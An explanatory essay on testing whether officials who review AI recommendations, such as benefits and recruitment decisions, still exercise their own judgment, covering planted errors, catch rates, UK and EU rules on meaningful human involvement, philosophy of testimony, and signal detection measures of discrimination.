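# Catching an AI adviser's mistakes as a test of human judgment

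## Why a person's response to bad advice matters

An AI adviser is a system that recommends an answer or an action to a person who has the authority to decide. Recruiters, lenders and benefits officials work with such systems. Because the person signs off on the result, an outsider often has trouble telling whether the person or the system really decided. One proposed test is to count how often the person noticed when the advice was wrong. The mistakes can be ones that a tester planted or ones that the system made by itself.

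Suppose an official in a benefits office receives a claim with payslips, bank statements and a tenancy agreement. An AI system reads the file and recommends a decision, such as refusing the claim because the claimant's savings are above the limit. The official can accept, change or reject the recommendation. The official is the *principal*, the person who receives the advice and has the authority to decide, and the AI system is the *adviser*.

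This official is invented, but the setting is fairly ordinary. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the scale in *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment. UK central government departments must publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, and by November 2025 the register held more than 100 systems, including tools for detecting welfare fraud and for scoring risk in Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The Department for Work and Pensions estimates that its algorithms for detecting Universal Credit fraud could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. Savings that large give a department some reason to want its officials to move quickly through the files.

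### Obedient systems and their instructions

An AI system that does exactly what people tell it to do is only as safe as their instructions. Suppose the head of a benefits department orders a system to reduce overpayments. An obedient system might stop every payment with incomplete paperwork. Overpayments would fall, but many people entitled to the money would not get it. The system would have followed its instruction, but the instruction was bad, and the head of department had not thought it through.

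One suggested remedy is to have AI systems advise people on what to ask for. An adviser could have pointed out, before anyone gave the order, that missing paperwork is weak evidence of fraud and that the order would harm people who struggle with forms. The human keeps the authority and gives better instructions.

This works only if the human can tell good advice from bad. The adviser might instead recommend cutting off anyone who fails to answer a single letter, and describe this as normal practice elsewhere. If the head of department would accept that as readily as the sensible warning, then the adviser has made the decision and the head's authority is a formality. Any flaw in the adviser, such as a gap in its data or an aim that nobody intended, passes into the instructions that the obedient system carries out, so the safety people hoped to get from obedience now depends on the adviser.

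A principal who always defers to a very good adviser will still mostly make good decisions. But the principal's signature adds no protection when the adviser is wrong, and that protection is much of the reason for having a human there. To provide it, the principal needs *independent judgment*, which means assessing the advice on grounds that do not come from the adviser alone. An official can do this by opening the bank statement to see what the savings are, but not by rereading the system's explanation of its own recommendation.

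### Why agreement reveals so little

How often the official agrees with the adviser reveals little about whether the official is evaluating the advice. When a recommendation is correct, an official who evaluates it carefully will usually accept it, as will one who approves everything. Their responses differ when the recommendation is wrong, because the careful official is more likely to reject it.

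In a hypothetical example, an AI adviser handles 100 claims and gets 95 right. Three officials review all 100 recommendations. One reads each file, one accepts every recommendation, and one reads nothing but rejects six recommendations at random to look busy.

| Official | Correct advice rejected (of 95) | Wrong advice rejected (of 5) | Total rejections | False rejection rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
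| Reads each file | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2% | 80% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Rejects six at random | 5.7 on average | 0.3 on average | 6 | 6% | 6% |

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong advice that the principal rejects or corrects. The *false rejection rate* is the share of correct advice that the principal rejects. Both numbers are necessary, since a principal who rejected every recommendation would have a perfect catch rate but would also reject all the correct advice.

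A supervisor who looked only at agreement would see 94% for the official who reads the files, 94% for the one who rejects at random, and 100% for the one who accepts everything. Checking the final decisions helps less than one might expect. If every rejection of wrong advice leads to the right decision, and every rejection of correct advice to a wrong one, the careful official makes 97 correct decisions and the one who accepts everything makes 95. A supervisor could easily put that difference down to luck. Almost all the information about who is judging comes from the five claims where the adviser was wrong, and the better the adviser, the fewer such claims there are.

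To calculate a catch rate, someone also has to know which recommendations were wrong. A *natural error* is a mistake the adviser made by itself. These mistakes do the damage in real life, but someone has to discover them first, perhaps because a claimant appeals or a second official works through the file from scratch. The method of discovery matters because an office that knew only about the mistakes its own officials had reported would calculate a catch rate of 100%, since it would never count the ones they missed.

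A *planted error* is a mistake that someone deliberately adds to the advice to see whether the principal notices. For example, a tester might change the savings figure in the system's summary so that the advice is to refuse a valid claim. The tester knows the right answer and can plant as many mistakes as necessary. However, an invented mistake may be easier or harder to spot than the adviser's own.

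### How regulators ask who is deciding

Regulators already have to settle whether a person or a machine made a decision, because different legal duties follow. Under the UK's data protection law, the UK GDPR, a decision about someone is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. If such a decision also has legal or similarly significant effects, the organisation must tell the person about it, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention. These provisions came in with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and took effect on 5 February 2026, as the lawyer Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. They replaced a general ban with narrow exceptions.

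A lot of money can depend on whether a decision counts as fully automated. In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* announced a penalty under the EU's version of the law, which is still a prohibition. The Dutch regulator had found that Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or after poor customer reviews. Uber has appealed. That case concerned full automation, and cases in which a person clicked the button are harder to decide.

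The ICO tried to say what makes the click count in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. In the chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, it gives a list of criteria that it describes as non-exhaustive. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome;
- have the ability to influence that outcome;
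- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every decision about a person. The ICO considers occasional spot-checks insufficient because the decisions nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement. Having humans design the system doesn't count either, since they did so long before the individual case came up. For example, if a system uses profiling to decide whether someone should get a social security benefit and how much, the ICO treats the decision as solely automated unless a human is meaningfully involved. By contrast, a personnel manager who reviews clocking-in data and then decides to warn an employee about lateness is meaningfully involved.

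Most of these criteria concern the reviewer's authority, training and timing. An official who reads every file and one who accepts everything could have the same job title, course certificate and override button. The last criterion concerns what the reviewer does with the case, and organisations will find it the hardest to demonstrate. The ICO wants a record of how the human was involved, which helps, but a record that someone looked at a file does not show that they would have spotted a mistake in it.

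The ICO's findings among employers suggest that the worry is practical. Alongside the draft guidance, the ICO published a report on recruitment that drew on voluntary engagement with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. Most of the employers thought that their automated tools only supported human decisions. But the ICO writes in the report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* that the evidence indicated they were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

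The typical tool gives each candidate a score for "fit". Employers said that hiring managers had to review the scores and choose manually who went through to the next stage. But the employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications. In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and a manager is trained to review them all. The manager concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked to reject each candidate.

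So the same manager can use their own judgment on one candidate and accept the tool's rating of another without question. This manager will not catch the mistake when the tool wrongly marks a good candidate red. The manager's catch rate might look excellent if the employer measured it only on candidates marked green.

The ICO's evidence is limited because employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator are not a random sample, and because the ICO inferred what managers were doing from how the process worked. It also did not report how many wrong scores managers let through. Still, the finding is a reason to be wary of what organisations say about their own checking. The ICO's impact assessment cites government research in which 84% of organisations said they checked automated outputs and 67% reported significant checking. Most employers in the recruitment report would presumably have said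 the same.

The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions is not yet final. The consultation ran until 29 May 2026, and the ICO's report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described the guidance as forthcoming. The draft will also inform a statutory code of practice. *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that courts will have to take that code into account in relevant cases. The final wording will therefore matter more than guidance usually does.

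EU lawmakers addressed the problem by focusing on the reviewer's state of mind. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the AI Act's rules on human oversight of "high-risk" systems, as they stood on 27 July 2026. This legal category includes recruitment tools, as Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. A company that provides such a system must supply it in a way that enables its overseers to understand its limitations and to disregard or reverse its output. Under paragraph 4(b), it must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking. The paragraph singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, as in the benefits official's case.

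None of this applies yet. In the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, lawmakers set new starting dates for the high-risk rules, Article 14 among them:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, such as recruitment;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I.

High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A benefits office with an older high-risk system could therefore have more than three years left to comply.

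Awareness is also a modest requirement, because an official can know about automation bias and still approve a wrong refusal late on a Friday. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, raises the difficulty of enforcing such a requirement and finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. That context includes the official's caseload, which the benefits office sets.

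Neither Article 14 nor the ICO's chapter on meaningful human involvement sets a catch rate for reviewers or asks anyone to plant errors. *Human review*, part of the ICO's separate toolkit for auditing AI systems, comes closer. Its "options to consider" include "mystery shopping exercises" that use deliberately misleading information to make sure the reviewer's input is meaningful. The wording is muddled, since the misleading information is supposed to come "if the human disagrees with the AI", but the idea is close to a planted error. The ICO does expect a log of each time a reviewer overrides the system, with the reasons. In the example above, that log would show six overrides each for the official who reads the files and the one who rejects at random, though the reasons might reveal which official was rejecting at random.

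## The argument from catching mistakes to retained judgment

A supervisor who plants a mistake and sees an official catch it knows for certain only that the official caught that mistake. The supervisor would like to draw the much broader conclusion that the official still exercises judgment over benefit claims, but this requires an argument with four premises.

1. Anyone who keeps rejecting wrong advice while accepting right advice has some ground for telling them apart.
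2. That ground is the principal's own, meaning that it does not come from the adviser alone.
3. The mistakes in the test resemble the mistakes that matter in the work.
4. What the principal does under test, the principal also does in ordinary work.

The conclusion is that the principal retains judgment in that domain. The ICO skips all four premises when it writes that mystery shopping "ensures" a reviewer's input is meaningful. The premises are plausible, but each can be false of someone whose catch rate looks excellent.

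### Grounds for rejecting advice

Someone who rejects every recommendation catches every error, even if their only reason is that they dislike being told what to do. This doesn't undermine the claim that telling right advice from wrong requires a ground, because this person isn't telling them apart. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms that guard them against misinformation from other people. They describe this vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, not of trust itself. Someone who distrusts everything pays as little attention to the quality of particular advice as someone who believes everything.

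Simple arithmetic shows why the premise holds. Suppose an official's response depends only on things unrelated to whether the advice is right, such as the official's mood or a coin toss. Then P(reject | wrong) = P(reject | right), and over many cases the catch rate will equal the false rejection rate. If a gap between the two rates lasts, the official must be responding to a difference between right and wrong advice, and that difference is the ground.

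The gap has to last because luck can produce a small one. In the earlier example, the official who rejected six of 100 recommendations at random had about a 27% chance of catching at least one of the five wrong ones. A supervisor who heard only about such a catch might well be impressed. How big a gap should count, and over how many cases, is a question of measurement.

It is harder to establish whose grounds a person is using to reject bad advice. Suppose a recruitment manager uses one AI system to rank candidates and a second to check the rankings. The second system flags rankings that look doubtful, and the manager rejects all the ones it flags. If the second system is good, the manager will have a high catch rate and a low false rejection rate, but the catch rate will fall to zero if someone switches that system off.

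The premise is literally true of this manager, since the ground does not come from the first adviser alone. But a warning is also advice, so the manager now has two advisers. A tester can plant false warnings to see whether the manager catches the second adviser's mistakes. If the manager goes along with those too, the two systems are making the decisions together.

A principal may sometimes use one machine to check another. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) counts following up a citation with AI, or checking a claim with a textbook or a teacher, as scrutiny equal to reasoning it through oneself. The person still has to request the checks and judge the results. A manager can do this after working through fifty warnings by hand and finding that the second system is reliable on qualifications but very poor on career breaks, and will overrule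 some of the warnings as a result.

A distinction from the philosophy of testimony, the study of how we learn from what others say, makes this more exact. In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker (1994) separates any independent evidence a listener already has for a claim from the support the claim gets because this speaker, about whom the listener knows certain things, has asserted it.

An official can have grounds for trusting the system on a claimant's savings that don't depend on the system's statements about its own accuracy. These could be independent evidence about the savings, such as a bank statement, or evidence of the system's reliability from having seen it get savings right many times. However, a good track record supports every recommendation about savings equally, including the wrong ones. To reject one and accept the next, the official needs independent evidence about the claims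 or some knowledge of where the system tends to go wrong. A high catch rate is therefore evidence that the official has one of these, and not only well-placed confidence in the system.

### From the test to the work

A tester might plant mistakes by typing new figures into the system's summaries, writing "£16,500" where the system would write "£16500". An official who noticed this could reject every summary with a comma in its figures. The official would have their own reason for each rejection, but the system's natural errors don't contain those commas. The official would therefore approve a tidy-looking refusal based on bad reasoning, such as one that counts money the claimant is holding for a relative as the claimant's savings.

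Odd formatting can be a useful warning sign, as when a bad scan of a payslip produces both garbled text and a wrong total. It doesn't help when the text is clean but the reasoning is bad, which is a particular danger with AI advisers. Kubsch points out that their fluent, confident prose seems trustworthy whether or not it is. A tester can find out what an official relies on by planting bad reasoning in clean text and harmless oddities in correct advice. An official who judges by appearance will miss the bad reasoning and reject the correct advice.

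Resemblance can also fail on a larger scale. A minister reads an AI adviser's brief on overpayments, corrects an outdated figure for the number of claimants and strikes out a reference to a law that Parliament has repealed. The brief ranks every policy option by how much money it would save, and the minister never asks whether that is the right way to rank them. This minister would get full marks on a test made up of factual errors, even though it was the adviser who chose saving money as the aim.

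The argument's conclusion applies only to a particular domain. In the minister's case, that domain is the facts in the brief, and the conclusion does not extend to the policy's goals just because they appear in the same document. This limit is important for the proposal to make obedient AI systems safer by having other systems advise the people who instruct them, because the worst instructions may contain no factual errors.

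It is hard to test a minister's judgment about aims, because the tester has to know the right answer and people disagree about what a minister should want. The minister's own commitments can partly stand in for that answer. If the minister has told Parliament that nobody entitled to a benefit should lose it, the tester could plant a brief whose ranking ignores wrongful refusals and see whether the minister objects. This works only if the commitment did not come from an earlier brief by the same adviser, since the minister would then be checking the adviser's work against its own earlier advice.

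Deferring on aims may in any case be more troubling than deferring on facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, you can uncontroversially be justified in believing a friend who says that the taco truck is open, but it is far less clear that the friend's word is enough when the claim is that eating carne asada is morally wrong. If that contrast holds, a minister who borrows an aim would have a weaker justification than one who borrows a statistic, even from an adviser who is good at both.

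The last premise is that people behave at work as they do under test, but many people could behave differently in the two settings. For example, a supervisor might give a reviewer fifty recommendations and mention that some contain mistakes. The reviewer might find nearly all of them, then approve everything the next week, when nobody mentions mistakes.

Kubsch criticises existing measures of vigilance for this reason. A task that asks people to evaluate a claim prompts them to check it, but nothing does so in ordinary use. Questionnaires also fall short, since a person who never checked has nothing to report. Workload can also break the link between test results and performance at work. The ICO tells organisations to give human reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time for their tasks. A catch rate measured in a quiet training room is weak evidence of how reviewers will perform in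 an office that provides neither.

### Monitoring and vigilance

Philosophers were debating how much a listener must check what a speaker says long before AI advisers existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the two main positions to David Hume and Thomas Reid. Reductionists hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Non-reductionists hold that listeners are entitled to believe what people tell them unless they have a "defeater", a reason to think the testimony is false or unlikely to be true.

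Fricker is a reductionist, and calls the presumptive right "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She thinks listeners should always monitor speakers instead. A listener monitors a speaker if, throughout the conversation, the listener would notice any signs of untrustworthiness and respond appropriately. This doesn't require an investigation. Much of it happens unconsciously, and a listener may be unable to say more than that the speaker "seemed perfectly normal". By that standard, an experienced official who feels that a file is wrong before knowing why may have a respectable ground for thinking so.

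Fricker's demand concerns what *would* happen, so a listener can meet it or fail it without any visible difference. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, describes Polyanna, a character the philosopher Sanford Goldberg invented to make this point. Polyanna thinks the best of everyone and would believe anything. As long as everyone around her tells the truth, she ends up with the same beliefs as a careful listener. In an office with an accurate adviser, her record would look fine for months. A planted error lets a supervisor see whether she catches a mistake when there is one.

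So Fricker's account gives the test a purpose, but it also gives reasons to expect low scores. She divides trustworthiness into sincerity and competence. She thinks insincerity often shows in a speaker's manner, while an honest mistake is harder to detect. A listener who stays alert may assume competence on everyday matters, such as the speaker's name or what they had for breakfast. On subjects that people often get wrong, the listener needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. An AI adviser's ordinary mistakes resemble honest error much more than lying, and people often get the savings rules for a means-tested benefit wrong. An official who knows nothing about the system's weaknesses would therefore fall short of Fricker's standard even before reading its recommendations.

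The comparison has limits, because Fricker is writing about people. She treats assessing a speaker as part of working out that person's beliefs and motives. She also doesn't count it as testimony when someone treats other creatures' sounds as a kind of barometer, useful only for how well they correlate with the facts. Even if an AI adviser is just such a barometer, as some people would say, the official would still need a reason to trust the reading.

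Goldberg and Henderson (2006), in *Monitoring and anti-reductionism in the epistemology of testimony*, replied that non-reductionists can demand monitoring too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents their view, a listener must have no defeaters and must also be on the lookout for them, so that if there were any, they would make a difference. Fricker had already doubted that this position was stable. She wrote in 1994 that a duty to keep a constant lookout is not very different from a duty to assess the speaker, and leaves little of the presumptive right.

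The two sides differ little for a catch test, since both require a listener who would notice trouble. But the reply bears on the premise that the principal's ground is their own. If Goldberg and Henderson are right, an official can properly accept a recommendation without positive evidence that the system is reliable, so long as the official would have noticed a problem. The official's own ground is then whatever would have led them to reject the recommendation, and it would be a mistake to mark them down for being unable to give independent reasons for each acceptance.

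Their exchange also suggests a limit on what a test result can show. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, infers from Goldberg and Henderson's definition that gullibility is relative to an environment. A habit of belief that lets in many falsehoods in one place may do little harm in another. In her reply, Fricker (2006), in *Varieties of anti-reductionism about testimony*, took gullibility to be a disposition that fails to screen out false testimony, which Michaelian treats as much the same idea. For an office, this dependence on environment means that the tested mistakes can stop resembling real ones. A new version of the adviser may make different mistakes, and last year's catch rate would then apply only to the old version.

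Michaelian himself challenged the assumption that monitoring works. Drawing on research into lie detection, he concluded that monitoring is no more reliable than blind trust. Herbert describes the typical experiment, in which people watch short videos of strangers, half of whom are lying, and say who is telling the truth. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Most results fall within a few points of that, and Michaelian generously assumed 57%.

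Those experiments mostly measure how well people read tone of voice and fidgeting. As Herbert accepts, it is unclear how they could test whether people compare a claim with what they already know. An official who can check a claim against a bank statement is in a much better position to judge it than someone trying to read a stranger's face.

Herbert has a different objection, which would stand even if monitoring worked well. Someone who wants mostly red marbles from a jar of 90 red and 10 blue could inspect each one, but drawing blindfolded would also work. Herbert argues that social norms make most speakers truthful, so a listener who believes everything will mostly believe truths. If reliability is all that matters, monitoring is redundant, and anyone who thinks knowledge requires it needs another reason.

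In the benefits office, Herbert's objection is correct about overall reliability, since an official who always defers to a good system will mostly be right. But a catch test is meant to show what the official adds when the system is wrong, which overall reliability doesn't measure. The objection is useful because supporters of the test have to say whether they care about overall reliability or about what the official adds.

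In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, Sperber (2013) answered another of Michaelian's criticisms by arguing that speakers' honesty is largely an effect of their listeners' vigilance. If so, the proportion of red marbles is not fixed and may fall once everybody starts reaching in blindfolded. Something similar could happen with an AI adviser if its developers learn about its mistakes mainly from the people who reject its advice.

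Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they also keep track of where others are going, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention when they need to. Sperber and colleagues object to the idea that people trust by default and become critical only when circumstances call for it, because it doesn't explain how anyone would recognise those circumstances without already being vigilant. A reviewer who has to be told about mistakes has the same problem, because no supervisor can announce the natural errors in advance.

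They also distinguish vigilance towards the source of a claim from vigilance towards its content. Checking the content means comparing it with the background beliefs that come to mind as one understands it. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. You know that medical training takes many years, so you must either doubt Lucy or give up your belief about Gil. Someone who didn't know how long the training takes would not notice the conflict. The premise about the principal's own ground therefore depends on what the principal knows, which becomes a serious difficulty when the adviser knows far more.

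Their discussion suggests that a badly designed test can underestimate people's judgment as well as overestimate it. In experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, participants learned supposed facts about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When the experimenters distracted them during the signal, participants tended to remember false statements as true. This seemed to show that people believe first and question later. But learning that a Monishna isn't a star has no further implications, and when later experimenters used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", automatic acceptance disappeared. Similarly, an official who accepts mistakes in a pointless exercise might catch the same ones when a real claimant's rent is at stake.

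### Ability and exercise

The four premises lead from catching mistakes to having judgment. An official who missed a mistake may still have judgment, because at least three things besides a lack of judgment can cause a miss. Supervisors will nevertheless be tempted to conclude from a miss that the official has none.

The official may be able to catch the mistake but not look for it. The reasons for not looking can be good, such as low stakes or an adviser with an excellent record, or they can be bad.

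The official may also notice a mistake and do nothing about it. Kubsch distinguishes between automatically checking a claim against what one knows and being disposed to act on the result. Reading experiments show that people slow down at statements that contradict their knowledge, even when their task is to ignore the contradiction. So an official may well hesitate over a strange savings figure, assume that the system has information they lack, and click "approve". More training in spotting mistakes would not help this official much.

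Finally, the official may lack a fact needed to catch the mistake. Suppose the system relies on a bank statement for an account that the claimant closed months ago, and nothing in the file mentions the closure. Anyone might accept the recommendation. In Kubsch's account, readers are right to trust a claim when nothing they know gives them reason to doubt it, and wrong to trust it because it sounded confident, whether or not the claim turns out to be true. A fair test must therefore plant errors that leave some trace the official could find.

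Different tests pick out different parts of this. The bottom row of the table is for someone who has already failed an announced test.

| Test | If the principal catches the mistakes | If the principal misses them |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced, in ordinary work | Has the ability and exercises it | May lack the ability or a fact, or may not have looked or acted |
| Announced beforehand | Has the ability, but may not exercise it at work | Probably lacks the ability or a fact |
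| Announced, with the missing fact added to the file | Had lacked only the fact | Probably lacks the ability |

A supervisor who wants to know both whether officials have the judgment to catch mistakes and whether they use it should start with the unannounced test, because an announcement puts people on their guard. Those who miss the mistakes should then take an announced test on comparable cases. Someone who fails only the unannounced test may need a smaller caseload or a reason to care, and someone who fails both needs a different remedy. When adding a missing fact, the supervisor should put it in the file without comment, since pointing it out would do the official's work for them.

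A capable official who lacks a fact might also realise that the file doesn't settle the question, and should then say so and ask for more evidence. A test that offers only "accept" and "reject" doesn't allow that response, and will record good judgment as a wrong answer or a lucky guess. Adding an option to ask for more evidence may not be enough, however. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, a preprint from July 2026, reports that effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. Some officials who would have admitted their ignorance when working alone may therefore accept an adviser's wrong recommendation.

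## How to measure whether someone can tell good advice from bad

Neither the agreement rate nor the catch rate is enough by itself, so a supervisor has to combine the catch rate with the false rejection rate, though how to do so is less obvious than it seems.

Suppose an adviser is right on 90 of 100 claims, and two officials each review all 100 recommendations.

| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
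| Wrong advice rejected (of 10) | 8 | 1 |
| Correct advice rejected (of 90) | 2 | 9 |
| Recommendations accepted (of 100) | 90 | 90 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 10% |
| False rejection rate | 2.2% | 10% |

The two officials agree with the adviser equally often, but B's rejections have nothing to do with the quality of the advice.

A third official, C, distrusts the system and rejects 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations and 72 of the 90 right ones. C's catch rate is 80%, the same as A's, but C's false rejection rate is also 80%.

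The simplest way to combine the two rates is to subtract the false rejection rate from the catch rate. This gives 78 percentage points for A and zero for B and C. These results seem sensible, but the difference also changes when an official becomes more or less willing to overrule the system, even if their ability stays the same.

### Discrimination and the threshold for rejecting

*Signal detection theory* distinguishes between how well someone can tell two kinds of thing apart and how ready they are to report one of them. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI systems and have to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs.

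The theory assumes that each recommendation causes the official some amount of suspicion. Wrong advice tends to cause more, but a correct recommendation about an unusual claim can look doubtful, and a wrong one can look normal. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve for correct advice and a second bell curve, of the same width but centred higher, for wrong advice. *Discrimination*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the person cannot tell correct advice from wrong, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, and the task gets easier as d′ grows.

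The official also has a threshold, and rejects any recommendation that causes more suspicion than that. With a lower threshold, the official rejects more wrong advice but also more right advice.

We can use the two rates to work out where the threshold and the two curves lie relative to each other, even though we can't observe suspicion directly. Official A rejects 2.2% of correct advice. In a bell curve, 2.2% of the area lies more than 2.01 standard deviations above the centre, so A's threshold is 2.01 above the centre of the curve for correct advice. A also rejects 80% of wrong advice, which puts the threshold 0.84 below the centre of the curve for wrong advice. The distance between the centres is therefore 2.01 + 0.84 = 2.85 standard deviations.

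The general formula is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For official A this is 0.84 − (−2.01) = 2.85. For official B it is −1.28 − (−1.28) = 0, and for official C it is 0.84 − 0.84 = 0.

Now suppose the office makes officials fill in a long form for every rejection. A becomes more reluctant to overrule the system and catches only half of the wrong recommendations. If A's discrimination is still 2.85, the false rejection rate should fall to about 0.2%, or one correct recommendation in 460. A supervisor who watched only the catch rate would see it drop from 80% to 50% and might send A on a training course, when the sensible remedy is a shorter form. (The best threshold depends on how often the adviser is wrong and on what each kind of mistake costs.)

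Researchers measure the threshold separately, usually as c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]. A positive value means that the official is reluctant to reject advice. In the original example, c is 0.58 for A, 1.28 for B and −0.84 for C, so B and C discriminate equally poorly, but B tends to accept advice and C tends to reject it. The sign of c depends on which response a paper counts as a "hit". *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) counts accepting correct advice as the hit, so a positive c in that paper means a tendency to reject. This choice does not affect d′.

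The formula breaks down when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common correction is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. The correction can mislead when the totals are very unequal. If 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong and an official accepts them all, the corrected rejection rates are 0.5/11 for wrong recommendations and 0.5/91 for right ones, or about 4.5% and 0.5%. These give a d′ of 0.85, though the official may not have read any of the files. A tester can avoid this by using equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, and should publish the raw counts either way.

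### From suspicion to the right answer

An official can suspect a mistake, reject the advice and still get the answer wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes identifying a system's inadequate behaviour from deciding whether to override it, and adds that the result also depends on how well the available interventions work.

For example, the adviser may calculate that a claimant has received £600 too much, when the correct figure is £380. Two officials might both think £600 looks high. One might approve it anyway, assuming that the system has information they lack. The other might reject it but work out £450, so the claimant still gets the wrong bill even though the official caught the error.

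A yes-or-no decision doesn't test this last step, because anyone who rejects a wrong "refuse" automatically arrives at a correct "pay". Testing it requires at least three options. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 46 participants used an AI tool to decide whether fictitious patients had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever. If the tool wrongly suggests dengue for a patient with influenza, a participant who rejects the suggestion can still wrongly choose the common cold.

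A tester can record separately whether someone doubts wrong advice, rejects it and finds the right answer. Suppose an official marks 9 of 10 wrong recommendations as doubtful, rejects 8 and reaches the right answer on 5. This official is suspicious enough but probably needs to know the rules better. The tester must also count how much correct advice the official marks as doubtful, because someone who marked everything would catch every mistake without telling good advice from bad. Asking people to mark doubtful advice alerts them to the possibility of mistakes, so it belongs in an announced test. Asking how confident they are in each answer is less suggestive, but a person can lack confidence without suspecting the adviser.

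All of this assumes that a recommendation is either right or wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. If a brief contains nineteen true statements and one false one, a tester will learn more by scoring the reader's response to each statement than by asking whether the reader accepted the whole brief. Matters of opinion are harder to score, and a catch rate for them means little unless the tester can defend the answer key.

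### First answers and final answers

Much of the research on AI advice uses the term *appropriate reliance*, which means following advice when it is right and not when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it. In 20 of them, participants answered a question by themselves, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer.

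The first answer makes it possible to see what the advice changed. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built a pair of measures on it, which half of the reviewed studies have adopted. They consider only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct refusal |
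| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Followed wrong advice |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct switch |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Ignored right advice |

The correct refusal rate is the number of correct refusals divided by the number of cases in which the first answer was right and the advice wrong. The correct switch rate is the number of correct switches divided by the number of cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice right. Schemmer and colleagues call these "relative self-reliance" and "relative AI reliance", respectively. It is important to keep the two rates separate because a stubborn person will do well on refusals and badly on switches, while a compliant person will do the reverse.

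Simpler measures don't show whether someone can tell good advice from bad. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the "switch fraction" as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes their answer to match the system's. Someone who switches in half of these disagreements might be switching only when the system is right, or switching at random. Raees and Papangelis argue that neither the switch fraction nor the rate of agreement shows whether reliance was appropriate. Of the studies they reviewed, eight report a switch fraction and eight report the rate of agreement.

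Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the rest also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it.

| Condition | Correct refusal rate | Correct switch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 71.87% | 29.59% |
| Verdict with highlighting | 69.45% | 38.87% |

Participants who saw only the verdict kept their first answer 72% of the time when it was right and 70% of the time when it was wrong, so they seem mostly to have stuck with whatever they had said. Schemmer and colleagues read the 72% as an indication that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree, but the 70% casts doubt on this.

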